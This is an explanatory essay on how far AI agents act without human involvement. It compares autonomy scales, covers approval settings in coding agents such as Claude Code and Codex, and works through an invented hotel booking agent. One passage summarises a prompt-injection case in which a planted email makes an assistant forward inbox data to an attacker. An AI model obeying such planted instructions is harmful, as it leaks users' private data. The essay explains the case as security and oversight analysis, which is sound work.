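# Intended and Effective Autonomy of AI Agents

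## What does it mean for an AI agent to be more or less autonomous?

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's order database. An agent's autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement. Some agents wait for a person's consent before doing anything of consequence, while others work for hours with nobody watching. People who build, regulate or investigate agents care about autonomy because it affects who could have stopped a mistake.

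An example in OpenAI's developer guide illustrates most of the vocabulary. A support agent has one tool, which cancels orders, and receives an instruction to cancel order 123. The model determines that it needs the tool and requests to use it on that order. This request is a tool call. The developer has marked the tool as needing approval, so the agent pauses until a person accepts or refuses. This pause is an approval step. If the person accepts, the tool cancels the order. A run is everything the agent does from receiving the task to stopping, and the trajectory is the ordered record of its steps.

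That run has a single tool call. A coding agent fixing a bug might read some files, edit two of them, run the tests and edit again. Its developer could require approval before all of those actions, a few of them, or none.

Researchers have no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the inconsistent usage back to the 1970s and shows that even the leading AI companies define the term differently. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions involve some kind of independence, but a system can be an agent and still have limited autonomy. The support agent above, for example, can't cancel anything without a person's approval. The confusion affects users too. Shome and colleagues (2026), cited by Lassiter and Bent, found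 people who hesitated over what to type because they didn't know how far an agent would go in response, and some who misunderstood when they needed to take over.

### Autonomy, capability and permission

Lassiter and Bent describe autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. The word "capacity" is slightly misleading because it makes autonomy sound like capability, which is what an agent can do well. An agent can be very good at a job that nobody lets it do alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) avoids this problem by defining autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Under this definition, a developer can choose how autonomous to make an agent even when its model and tools are fixed.

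Permission covers what an agent's credentials and settings technically allow it to do, whether or not anyone intended it. Other writers use different terms for roughly the same idea. Feng and colleagues treat access to tools as part of "agency", and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for the tools, permissions and systems within an agent's reach.

An agent can have autonomy, capability or permission with very little of the other two. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can only call a calculator, but runs continuously in the background and works through large volumes of sums without supervision. It has a lot of autonomy but hardly any permission or breadth of skill. They also describe an agent that scores well on benchmarks but has to consult its user before each action. If that agent runs in an isolated test environment, it has capability but neither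 autonomy nor much permission. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses such an environment as one of its examples of how access varies between identical models. An agent that performs badly on long tasks and needs approval for everything it does, but holds an administrator's password, has permission with little capability or autonomy.

There is some evidence that autonomy depends on more than capability in practice, as well as in thought experiments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile of this time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas each new model should have brought a jump if autonomy were purely a product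 of capability. This evidence is only suggestive, because working time is a rough proxy for autonomy (a better model may finish the same job sooner) and the population of users was changing quickly over the same months.

Autonomy is easier to distinguish from permission, because some products have a separate setting for each. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a sandbox mode, which sets what the agent can technically do (where it can write files, whether it can reach the network), and an approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask. A user can give the agent broad access and still require it to ask, or confine it to one folder and let it run without asking.

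The distinction between permission and autonomy matters for security because each calls for a different repair. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a list of security risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email through a plugin that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that cause the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could replace the plugin with one that only reads mail, or keep it and log in to the mail service with read-only rights. Both repairs reduce permission, though OWASP classifies them separately, under excess functionality and excess permissions. The assistant still summarises mail unsupervised. Alternatively, the developer could leave all the access in place and require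 the user to review every draft and press "send". That repair reduces autonomy, and its effectiveness depends on how carefully the user reads the drafts.

The August 2026 edition of OWASP's list still names excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy as the main causes of the problem, and moves the entry from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

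*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on regulated industries, treats autonomy and access as independent axes. It describes low autonomy as often a deliberate choice in high-stakes work, where checkpoints keep a person accountable for the decision. Legal rules can limit access by restricting the data an agent can open, or limit autonomy by reserving certain decisions for a human.

A designer can choose the three properties separately, but they affect one another once an agent is running. Under one Codex policy, the agent works freely inside its sandbox and asks only when it needs to go beyond it, so enlarging the sandbox also reduces how often it asks. In Anthropic's data, when Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to request missing credentials or access. An agent with less access had to go back to a person more often, even with the same approval settings.

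### Intended and effective autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes both ends of the range. At the low end, an agent writes code that makes private data public, and a person approves and deploys it. At the high end, a user authorises an agent to act continuously without human intervention, and the agent runs insecure code that nobody has checked beforehand. Things go wrong in both cases. At the low end, a person makes the final decision, but that decision can still be a bad one.

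Several groups have divided the range between such extremes into numbered levels. But even a single continuous scale is a simplification. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign blame when AI is involved, treats autonomy as continuous but also multidimensional, and as dependent partly on the deployment context.

Pustozerova and colleagues then distinguish between intended and effective autonomy, and most of the later argument depends on this distinction. An agent's designers decide its "theoretical (intended) autonomy", which may differ by type of action, component, tool or point of execution. Its effective autonomy is the degree of autonomy it has at each step of the trajectory when it runs. They call effective autonomy crucial for understanding an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system's development, use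 or malfunction leads to harm.

Pustozerova and colleagues base the distinction between intended and effective autonomy on expert judgement about what investigators need. They ran no experiment on it, don't estimate how often the two differ, and leave the question of how to document autonomy to future work. Two editorial authors wrote the paper with input from 23 experts in universities and industry, each contributing within their own field. According to a note on the first page, authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every part. The paper covers security incidents, in which somebody attacks or compromises an agent, but they suggest that the same description of an agent could also be used for safety incidents, in which the system itself harms outsiders.

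The idea is still sensible, and the same paper makes a similar distinction between the tools available to an agent and the tools it uses in a given run. These may differ, much as Android apps often request more permissions than they use. A list of available tools is therefore not enough to reconstruct a break-in.

Pustozerova and colleagues place intended autonomy in the design phase, but their own example of high autonomy starts with a user's authorisation, which normally comes after the design is finished. The definition therefore also has to cover settings chosen later by a user or a deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use). It also doesn't clearly distinguish "theoretical" from "intended" autonomy. Suppose the company with the support agent adds a second tool, for editing orders, and nobody marks it as needing approval. Reducing an order to zero items has the same effect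 as cancelling it, so the design now allows the agent to cancel orders alone. This freedom is part of the agent's theoretical autonomy, if that means whatever the design makes possible, but nobody intended it. From here on, intended autonomy means the autonomy that developers, deployers or users meant the agent to have when they fixed its design and settings, which excludes this unintended ability to cancel orders.

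Two definitions of autonomy that seem to conflict are mostly about different things. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how developers *design* an agent to operate, which is intended autonomy. Anthropic's researchers describe effective autonomy. They argue that autonomy emerges in a deployment from the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design, and is not a fixed property of a model or system. This fits their conclusion that testing before release can't fully characterise autonomy.

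### Two readings of "effective"

Pustozerova and colleagues use "effective" in two senses. In their main text, they want reports to document autonomy "by design and in effect over time", which sounds like it means the rules in force, such as which approval settings applied when the agent took the step. In their list of things to report, they describe effective autonomy as "Actual autonomy exercised at time of incident", which sounds more like what the people and the agent really did.

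The answers often agree, but they differ when the person whom the agent asks for approval doesn't read the request. Suppose that, after thirty-nine harmless requests in one afternoon, the person clicks "approve" on the fortieth without looking at the command. The agent had little autonomy judged by the settings in force, since it couldn't continue without a human's approval, but a great deal judged by the involvement that took place, since no human assessed the command.

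An approval step may not involve a person. For example, OpenAI lets Codex users route eligible approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of to themselves. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI, so they could count such a review as user involvement. Here, autonomy is about the involvement of *people*, so a second AI system's approval doesn't reduce the agent's autonomy, though the check may be useful.

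The mismatch can also run in the other direction, when a user switches off all approval requests but watches the screen closely, ready to step in. Anthropic's researchers found signs of this in Claude Code. Newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. At least some experienced users were evidently still supervising the agent, which their settings alone wouldn't show.

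From here on, effective autonomy means how independent an agent actually was at a given point in a run, given the human involvement that took place. Involvement includes responding to approval requests and watching the agent with a working means of stopping it. The settings in force are the approval rules that applied at that point. They are usually the best available evidence of effective autonomy, but they are not the same as effective autonomy.

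This choice makes autonomy harder to measure. Settings are easy to look up afterwards, but a logged click on "approve" doesn't show whether the person read anything. Measurements may also overstate human involvement. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude judge whether a person was involved in individual tool calls, it was nearly always correct when it found nobody, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so they treat their figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

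An unread approval still counts for something, because the agent paused and the person could have refused, which isn't possible when an agent has no approval step. How much it counts is a matter of judgement, and probably depends on how long the agent paused and how legible the request was. At the low end of their spectrum, Pustozerova and colleagues place a person who presses "approve" on code that exposes private data, but they don't specify whether that person read the code. The case belongs there if the person did. If the person just clicked, the settings in force still belong at the low end, but the agent's effective autonomy was much closer to that of the agent running insecure code with nobody there.

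## Which scales place an agent on the spectrum, and do they agree?

Feng and colleagues divide the spectrum into five levels, according to the role an agent's design gives its user. Each level is named after that role, and the level with the most autonomy is called "observer".

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user controls | Example products (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
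| 1 | Operator | The user | Starts or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Can edit the agent's work and take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Can pause the agent and request changes, but often can't take over | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approves consequential actions, helps when the agent is stuck, and may choose in advance when it must ask | Devin, SWE-agent |
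| 5 | Observer | The agent | Can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with one agent that receives the same request at each level. The agent can use a web browser, run code and write documents, and the user wants to understand generative AI's economic impact in the United States since ChatGPT's release. At level 1, the user does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, leaving the reading to the agent but doing the data analysis themselves. At level 3, the agent does most of the work but asks the user which areas of the literature to explore. If the user doesn't want the data analysis yet, they have to tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan. At level 4, the agent shows its plan only for information,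 but it still asks the user for a password, for example, or for approval of the report format it has picked. At level 5, the user receives a finished report and can only watch the agent or shut it down while it works.

### Autonomy as a design decision

The model, the tools and the computer are the same in all five versions, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision. They give several reasons for choosing less than the maximum. People learning a skill may want to do some of the work themselves. Level 1 suits high-stakes expert work, while level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions, where an occasional error does little damage. They are wary of level 5, but think it could make sense in a closed test environment, or where the material is so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

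The example shows that one model can fill very different roles, but not every model suits every role. An agent that gets stuck on half its tasks would make a poor level 5 agent, whatever its developer decided. Feng and colleagues accept that capability may influence autonomy, and in their proposed test for assigning levels, it has quite a strong influence. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help and classes it as level 5 if it reaches a chosen score. Otherwise, the evaluator adds user involvement, round by round, until the agent succeeds. An agent with a better model would need less help and so could earn a higher level, even if its developer hadn't changed when it asks for approval. The test seems to measure how much autonomy an agent can handle rather than how much its designers gave it.

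Feng and colleagues want to use the levels for "autonomy certificates". A certificate is a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. To get one, a developer submits a working copy of the agent to an outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, along with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body runs its own private tests and issues the certificate if the agent passes. Other developers and other agents can read the certificate in the agent's metadata. A change of tools or environment can invalidate the certificate. For instance, a new tool for altering a database creates new situations in which the agent might need to ask for approval.

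Certificates could help people who combine agents from different developers. A group of only level 1 agents would make no progress because they would all be waiting for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might hardly communicate and be difficult to steer or audit. With certificates, evaluators could also test long-term planning more rigorously in agents at levels 4 and 5, and the timing of feedback requests more rigorously in agents at levels 2 and 3.

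However, a certificate would cover the agent, not its user. A level 4 agent whose user approves every request unread would have the same certificate as one whose user studies each request. Feng and colleagues list approving requests unread, or "rubber stamping", as an open problem for level 4. They also give an example in which an agent's level is a poor guide to its risk. One agent can earn money alone, while another fails alone but would succeed if a user gave it one simple approval. A safety framework that tests only for full independence would rate the second agent safer, although Feng and colleagues consider the two about equally risky.

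### The older scales and the OECD's four levels

Engineers used numbered levels of automation long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* quotes some of the levels in between. At level 3, the computer "narrows the selection down to a few" options. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the human agrees. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out.

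From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without permission, and the levels differ mostly in what it tells the human. At level 7 the computer always reports what it did, whereas at level 9 it "informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to". Feng and colleagues don't have separate levels for how much the human is told. They assume that users of a level 5 agent can monitor it through activity logs, which wouldn't help much if the agent controlled what went into them.

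Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens kept the idea of levels in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), but applied it separately to four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Suppose a support agent looks up a customer's order, works out that a refund is due, waits for an employee to decide, and pays the refund if the employee agrees. Automation is high at every stage except the decision. A single number for the whole task would not show that the employee contributed only at that stage.

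The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a shorter scale in its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*. It has four levels of "action autonomy", which the OECD traces to work in aviation from 1987:

- **No-action autonomy:** the system makes recommendations, which the human can use or ignore.
- **Low-action autonomy:** the system acts if the human agrees.
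- **Medium-action autonomy:** the system acts unless the human vetoes the action.
- **High-action autonomy:** the system acts without human involvement.

Low-action autonomy corresponds roughly to Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, medium to level 6, and high to everything above that. The OECD's more recent paper on AI agents, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), describes the same four levels, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, so these aren't a new scale designed for agents. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, leaves a typology that would distinguish agents by their level of autonomy for later work.

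### Where does approval belong?

The scales disagree about where to place an agent that needs a human's approval to act. Pustozerova and colleagues put it at the low end of the spectrum, and the OECD also calls its autonomy "low". Sheridan and Verplank put it in the middle, while Feng and colleagues put it at level 4 out of 5. Some researchers who classify incidents avoid this disagreement by using their own labels. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has a separate category for an "approval-gated copilot", and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes only between cases where the user took part in every decision and cases where the agent led the task.

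The disagreement would matter if anybody attached rules to the levels. Under the certificate scheme, an agent that asks for approval before consequential actions could belong to the group that gets the most rigorous planning tests. A regulator using the OECD's scale might classify the same agent as low-autonomy because of that approval step. The OECD's warning about policy risks focuses on systems with high-action autonomy.

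Perhaps the scales simply refer to different amounts of approval. Feng and colleagues' levels give good support for this. At level 1, the agent generally needs the user to start or approve its actions, while at level 4 it seeks approval only for consequential ones. They also describe an agent that must consult its user before each action as having low autonomy, so they would agree with the OECD that an agent has little autonomy if it can't do anything without permission.

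But the amount of approval doesn't explain the whole disagreement. In Pustozerova and colleagues' example of the code that exposes private data, the human gives one approval, at the end, and there is no sign that they also approved each edit. An agent that does all the work alone and then asks for permission to deploy fits Feng and colleagues' level 4 well, so the same event belongs near the top of their scale but near the bottom of Pustozerova and colleagues' scale.

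The remaining difference is what the scales rate. The OECD's levels and Pustozerova and colleagues' example concern who had the final say over a particular action. Feng and colleagues rate the working relationship over a whole task, including who made the plan and how often the user contributed. These ratings can differ, because a person can have the final say over one action after contributing nothing to the many before it.

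For example, suppose a coding agent fixes bugs in an online shop. It plans the repair, edits a test copy of the shop's code and runs the tests, all without asking and with nobody watching. It always reports what it has done, and it waits for the user's approval before releasing the fix to the live site. None of the papers rates this agent, but their definitions give roughly the following results.

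| Scale | Editing and testing | Releasing the fix | The agent as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Not rated separately | Not rated separately | Level 4 of 5 |
| OECD | High | Low | No rule for combining the two |
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 7 of 10 | Level 5 of 10 | No rule for combining the two |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | High at all four stages | High, except at the decision stage | A profile instead of one number |
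| Pustozerova and colleagues | Near the high end | Near the low end | Varies over the run |

If the user changes the settings so that the agent must also ask before every edit and test, the whole run becomes low-autonomy on the OECD's scale. Feng and colleagues' levels are harder to apply. Approval before every action is a level 1 control, but at level 1 the user also does the planning. This agent still plans the entire repair, which is typical of level 3 or 4. Given what Feng and colleagues say about agents that must always consult the user, level 1 is probably the closest match, though an imperfect one.

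The scales also disagree about a user who watches and can step in. On the OECD's scale, a veto leaves the agent with more autonomy than an approval step does, because the agent goes ahead if the human does nothing. Feng and colleagues treat the power to take over at any moment as part of a close collaboration, so it is characteristic of their level 2, well below the approver. At their level 5, the user can only switch the agent off. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, by Damir Safin and Dian Balta, adapts these five levels, but its level 5 user "monitors and can intervene". Both papers call the level 5 user an "observer", though the two users have noticeably different powers.

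### Driving automation: levels by design intent

The best-known numbered levels are probably the ones for cars, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016. Its levels run from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). At level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At level 4, the system can bring the car to a safe stop if nobody responds. At level 5, it can also drive anywhere a typically skilled human could.

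SAE International says these levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level. A level instead expresses the manufacturer's design intent for the feature. Neither poor performance nor misuse automatically changes it. If the user of a level 3 feature falls asleep at the wheel, the feature is still level 3, and the user's role is still to be ready to take over. Similarly, a feature designed for level 4 remains level 4 even while a test driver supervises it on public roads.

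This makes J3016 a scale of intended autonomy. The level can change during a trip because it depends on the feature in use, and one car may have a level 2 feature for the motorway and a level 4 feature for parking. If a car crashes with a level 3 feature switched on, an investigator can infer from the level what the driver was supposed to do, but needs records of the trip to find out whether the car signalled the driver to take over and whether the driver was awake to respond. By contrast, *The Agent Incident Registry* codes the authority that an agent exercised in the event rather than the maximum that its maker advertised.

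SAE International's point about testing also complicates autonomy certificates, which depend on an outside body checking an agent's level. Some of the checking should be easier for agents than for cars. If ordinary software blocks every release until the user approves it, an evaluator can inspect that rule directly. At level 3, though, the agent has to judge when the user's advice would be valuable, and even at level 4 it may have to work out which actions are consequential. No finite set of tests can cover every situation in which it might judge badly. A certificate for such an agent would be evidence of its usual behaviour rather than a guarantee that it never exceeds its level.

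### Is one line enough?

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, wanted to abandon levels of autonomy. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) argued that levels were of little help in designing systems because they focused attention on the computer rather than on how the human and the computer work together. It also objected that levels encourage people to imagine a system operating at one level for an entire mission, when the division of work can change between phases. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven legal frameworks, lists a "levels-of-autonomy fallacy" among four recurring failures in how those frameworks define agentic AI.

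The board's first objection is weaker against Feng and colleagues, who based their levels on the user's role. The second still applies to them, because the coding agent above goes from acting alone to waiting for permission within a single run. It applies even more to products that let the user choose when the agent must ask, because changing that setting can change the product's level.

Another objection is that agents with the same autonomy can do very different amounts of damage. Safin and Balta therefore use two axes, each with five levels. The first is autonomy, adapted from Feng and colleagues. The second is "agency", meaning what the system can perceive and affect, which is close to what permission means here. Their agency levels are as follows:

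1. The agent only reasons about material that it receives, without any tools.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as code that runs in isolation.
3. It can read external sources but not change them.
4. It can make external changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make external changes that are costly to undo, such as payments or final legal submissions.

This scheme can place two agents far apart even if both work almost entirely unsupervised. For example, one agent might scan new legislation and post summaries to an internal dashboard, while another completes contract filings and writes to official records at every step. Safin and Balta think the first is viable even under strict rules, while the second faces the highest barriers to deployment. Their scheme also treats the need for human approval as a matter of autonomy, and reversibility as a property of the action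 itself. The coding agent's work on the test copy is at about agency level 2. Releasing the fix is at level 4 if the shop can easily restore the old version, and at level 5 if the fix permanently deletes customer records.

Safin and Balta argue that a designer in a regulated field can't choose a level on one axis without considering the other. As autonomy rises, people have fewer opportunities to catch mistakes, so the designer has to restrict the agent to what its model can handle reliably on its own. Legal requirements for human oversight also restrict the agent more as the consequences of its actions grow. This seems right as a general tendency, but nobody has measured it here. Safin and Balta draw curves showing which combinations would be equally viable, but describe them as a sketch with no formal relationship behind it.

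Two axes may not be enough either. J3016 also lacks an axis, because it uses one set of levels for both who does the driving and the conditions in which a feature works (certain roads, speeds or weather), although the two are independent. SAE International acknowledges that it combines them for simplicity. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have therefore been at level 4 for decades, even though a level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs much more advanced technology. For this reason SAE International doesn't treat a higher level as better or more sophisticated.

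Each extra axis makes a description more accurate but harder to use. Safin and Balta's scheme has 25 possible combinations. A scheme built from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, with four stages and ten levels for each, would have 10,000. Few buyers or legislators would learn such a scheme, which is the best argument for simple levels. SAE International defends its own levels mainly because they help people communicate. The levels clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers specify which systems a rule covers, and provide a convenient shorthand. Everyday words serve these purposes badly. Some people use "autonomous" only for level 5 cars and others use it for any level of driving automation, which is one reason SAE International avoids the word.

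The two sides partly have different uses in mind. The Defense Science Board was concerned with system design, where a single number is a poor guide to dividing up the work. A number can still be a useful label for a finished product, especially if the conditions are stated along with the level, as is SAE International's practice. For the coding agent, a label such as "level 4, with access to the live site and approval required only for releases" would tell a buyer most of what they need to know about the intended arrangement. After a faulty release, an investigator would still have to find out whether the approval step was switched on that day and whether anyone read the request.

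## How is intended autonomy set, and why does it vary by action, tool and moment?

Intended autonomy usually results from several decisions by different people. A developer ships an agent with default settings. A deployer, such as a company that gives the agent to its staff, can tighten or loosen some of them. A user then chooses a setting for a session and may add conditions for a single task, such as "show me the email before you send it".

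### Who decides, and when?

Claude Code has all four of these layers. Its main control is the "permission mode", which sets what the agent can do during a session without asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, a session started in a terminal uses the mode the user chose at launch. If the user didn't choose one, it uses the mode specified in the settings files, or the built-in default if they don't specify one.

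Settings can be stored in several files, and Anthropic notes that the choice of file determines who a setting applies to. In an older version of its documentation, Anthropic ranked a person's own settings for a project above the team's shared project settings, and both above the person's general preferences. A company's security policies applied regardless of these settings.

A company can set a default or a limit. If the default is "Manual" mode, in which the agent asks before most edits and commands, an engineer can still start a session in another mode or switch partway through. But an engineer can't select a mode that the company has disabled in its centrally managed settings.

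The layers can interact in odd ways. Anthropic doesn't let a project's own settings files switch on "auto" mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. If a project file sets auto mode, the program ignores that setting and uses the built-in default, even if the user's general preference is Manual. In recent versions, the built-in default is usually auto mode. So, on a literal reading of the documentation, a project file that sets auto mode can still cause a session to start in it.

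The built-in default has also changed. At first, developers had to enable auto mode themselves, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. From version 2.1.283, ordinary interactive sessions start in auto mode on every subscription plan. The program displays a notice the first time this happens, and people who had already chosen another mode generally keep it. Sessions still start in Manual mode at organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. For everyone else who never changed the setting, the update raised intended autonomy, because review by a second AI model doesn't count as human involvement.

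Writers differ on when an agent's autonomy is decided. Pustozerova and colleagues place the decision in the design phase, and Feng and colleagues also treat it as the developer's choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, includes platforms on which businesses build their own agents. On these platforms, the customer designs the agent by choosing its triggers, actions and safeguards, long after the developer has finished designing the platform. A Claude Code user can also change its mode during a run.

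These accounts mostly describe different layers, so they don't contradict each other. But a claim that an agent exceeded its intended autonomy is incomplete unless it specifies whose intention and when they had it. For example, a company might set Manual mode as the default and hope everyone keeps it, while an engineer is entitled to switch to auto mode.

### An invented example: the booking website

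Pustozerova and colleagues don't work through a case in which autonomy varies by action, tool, component and moment, so the following one is invented.

A small hotel group's booking website charges some guests for an extra night if their stay includes the weekend when the clocks change. An engineer asks a coding agent to find and fix the fault and put things right with the guests. The agent can edit code, run commands, look up bookings, send emails and issue refunds.

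Feng and colleagues' levels describe a whole agent, so the OECD's levels are more useful here: high (the agent acts alone), medium (subject to a veto), low (only with consent) and none (advice only). The engineer and the hotel group might settle on these levels:

| Action | Intended autonomy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the website's code | High | Nothing changes, and the code contains no guest data |
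| Edit and test a copy of the code | High | Easy to undo, and affects only the engineer |
| Open guests' booking records | Low | Nothing changes, but the records contain private data |
| Block new bookings for the affected weekend | Medium | Easy to undo, and waiting for consent could mean more overcharged guests |
| Release the fix to the live site | Low | The old version is easy to restore, but a bad release affects every visitor until then |
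| Email the overcharged guests | Low | Nobody can unsend an email, and guests will treat it as the company's word |
| Refund the guests | Low | Money sent to the wrong person is hard to recover |
| Delete the incorrect invoices | None | Permanent, and the company may need the invoices for its accounts |

The right level of autonomy depends on how much is at stake, whether anyone can reverse the action, and who would suffer from a mistake. The type of action is only a rough guide. Reading is usually harmless, but guests would have good reason to object if an agent browsed their records unnecessarily. Nobody would mind if the agent deleted a temporary file it had made in the test copy, even though deleting is usually risky.

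Intended autonomy also depends on how urgent an action is. Blocking new bookings costs the hotels some sales, so the manager should have a say. But if the manager didn't look at their phone for three hours, the website would keep overcharging people while the agent waited for approval. A veto suits this action better. The agent messages the manager, waits ten minutes and goes ahead unless the manager objects.

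The table also differs from a list of permissions. The agent's credentials allow it to issue refunds, but it still has to ask each time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) similarly distinguishes between access to data, the right to draw inferences from it, the right to use tools and the right to take actions. Traditional access control covers only the first of these, and the paper argues for controlling the others at the moment of action. It presents these categories as a working vocabulary rather than an established classification.

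### Why not give the agent a single level?

The agent's highest level of autonomy is high, but so is that of an agent that refunds guests without asking anybody. Its lowest level is none, which is also true of an agent that only gives advice.

An average is worse. If the levels are numbered from 1 (none) to 4 (high), the eight rows average 2.5, halfway between needing consent and acting unless vetoed, but the agent doesn't handle any of these actions that way. The average also depends on how the actions are grouped into rows. Giving editing and testing separate rows would raise it to about 2.7 without any change in the agent.

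The more basic problem is that these numbers are ranks. High is more autonomous than medium, but the scale doesn't specify by how much, so numbering the levels 1, 2, 3 and 10 would be just as legitimate. A second agent with medium autonomy for all eight actions would average 3 under either numbering. The booking agent averages 2.5 under the first numbering and 4 under the other, so the choice of numbering determines which agent seems more autonomous.

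The median avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the levels. Here the median is low, which is correct for half of the actions but does not show that the agent edits code unsupervised.

If a buyer insists on one label, the most informative is probably the highest autonomy level among the actions that are hard to undo. For the booking agent this level is low, so the buyer at least knows that the agent can't email guests or spend money without consent. But somebody still has to decide which actions are hard to undo, and the table is short enough for the buyer to read instead.

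### Tools, components and moments

The right level of autonomy can depend on the tool, even when the result is the same. Suppose a guest's booking has the wrong departure date. The agent could correct it through the website's administration page, which checks that the room is free and keeps a history of changes. It could also use a database command, which does neither. The hotel group could reasonably let the agent use the page unless somebody objects, but require consent for the command.

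Some products have settings for individual tools. In Claude Code, the maker of an external tool can mark it as requiring the user's input, and the program will then ask the user even if another rule would allow the call. An organisation can also require approval for particular tools. If the agent is running in a mode that never asks for approval, the program refuses any call that needs it.

A session's permission mode can override a tool's setting, even one called "always_ask". Developers can give a tool this policy in one version of Anthropic's toolkit for building their own agents on the same software. No rule that allows the tool in advance will override the policy. However, in three of the permission modes, including auto, the software can approve a call before the developer's own approval code runs.

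Intended autonomy can also differ between components. The booking agent might start a sub-agent, a second agent working under its direction, to search a month of error logs. If the sub-agent can only read, it could safely work without interruption while the main agent still needs approval to release anything. A sub-agent gets its instructions from another agent, so perhaps no person has read them. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the main agent may decide during the run which sub-agents to use. A designer can set each component's level in advance but may not know which components will do the work.

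Claude Code lets a sub-agent's definition set its own permission mode, but ignores that setting in auto mode. Instead, the second AI model reviews the sub-agent at three points. It reviews the task before the sub-agent starts. During the work, the sub-agent's actions are subject to the same rules as the main agent's. At the end, the model checks the work and the final report before the main agent reads it. If the model finds a problem then, the main agent still gets the report, but with a warning.

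Intended autonomy can change over time, most clearly when an agent plans its work first. The engineer could let the booking agent read freely while it diagnoses the fault, but forbid it to edit anything until they have approved its plan. After that, it could edit and test the copy without asking. The hotel group might ban all releases on the eve of a busy weekend, when nobody would be around to fix a mistake, even though the same release would be fine on a Tuesday.

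Claude Code has a "plan" mode, in which the agent explores the code and writes a plan. Edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan. When approving it, the user chooses whether to let the agent continue in auto mode or to review each edit, so the same answer also sets the agent's autonomy for the steps that follow.

Permissions can also depend on what happened earlier in the run. In auto mode, the agent can delete a job it created earlier in the session, but by default the second model blocks it from permanently destroying files that existed before the session. The second model also blocks the agent from rewriting the latest saved set of code changes if somebody else made them.

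Repeated refusals can reduce autonomy. After the second model has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If the agent is running unattended and cannot ask the user, the action stays blocked and the agent continues working.

A user's answers can increase autonomy too. When Claude Code asks to run a command or edit a file, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic explains that for commands, this generally creates a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project, while for file edits it lasts only until the session ends. An engineer who picks this option for a command to save time may therefore be setting the agent's intended autonomy for months, perhaps without considering future sessions.

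### Enforced limits and instructions

Claude Code's six permission modes differ in which actions the agent can take without asking the user and in what happens to other actions. The table simplifies the modes slightly.

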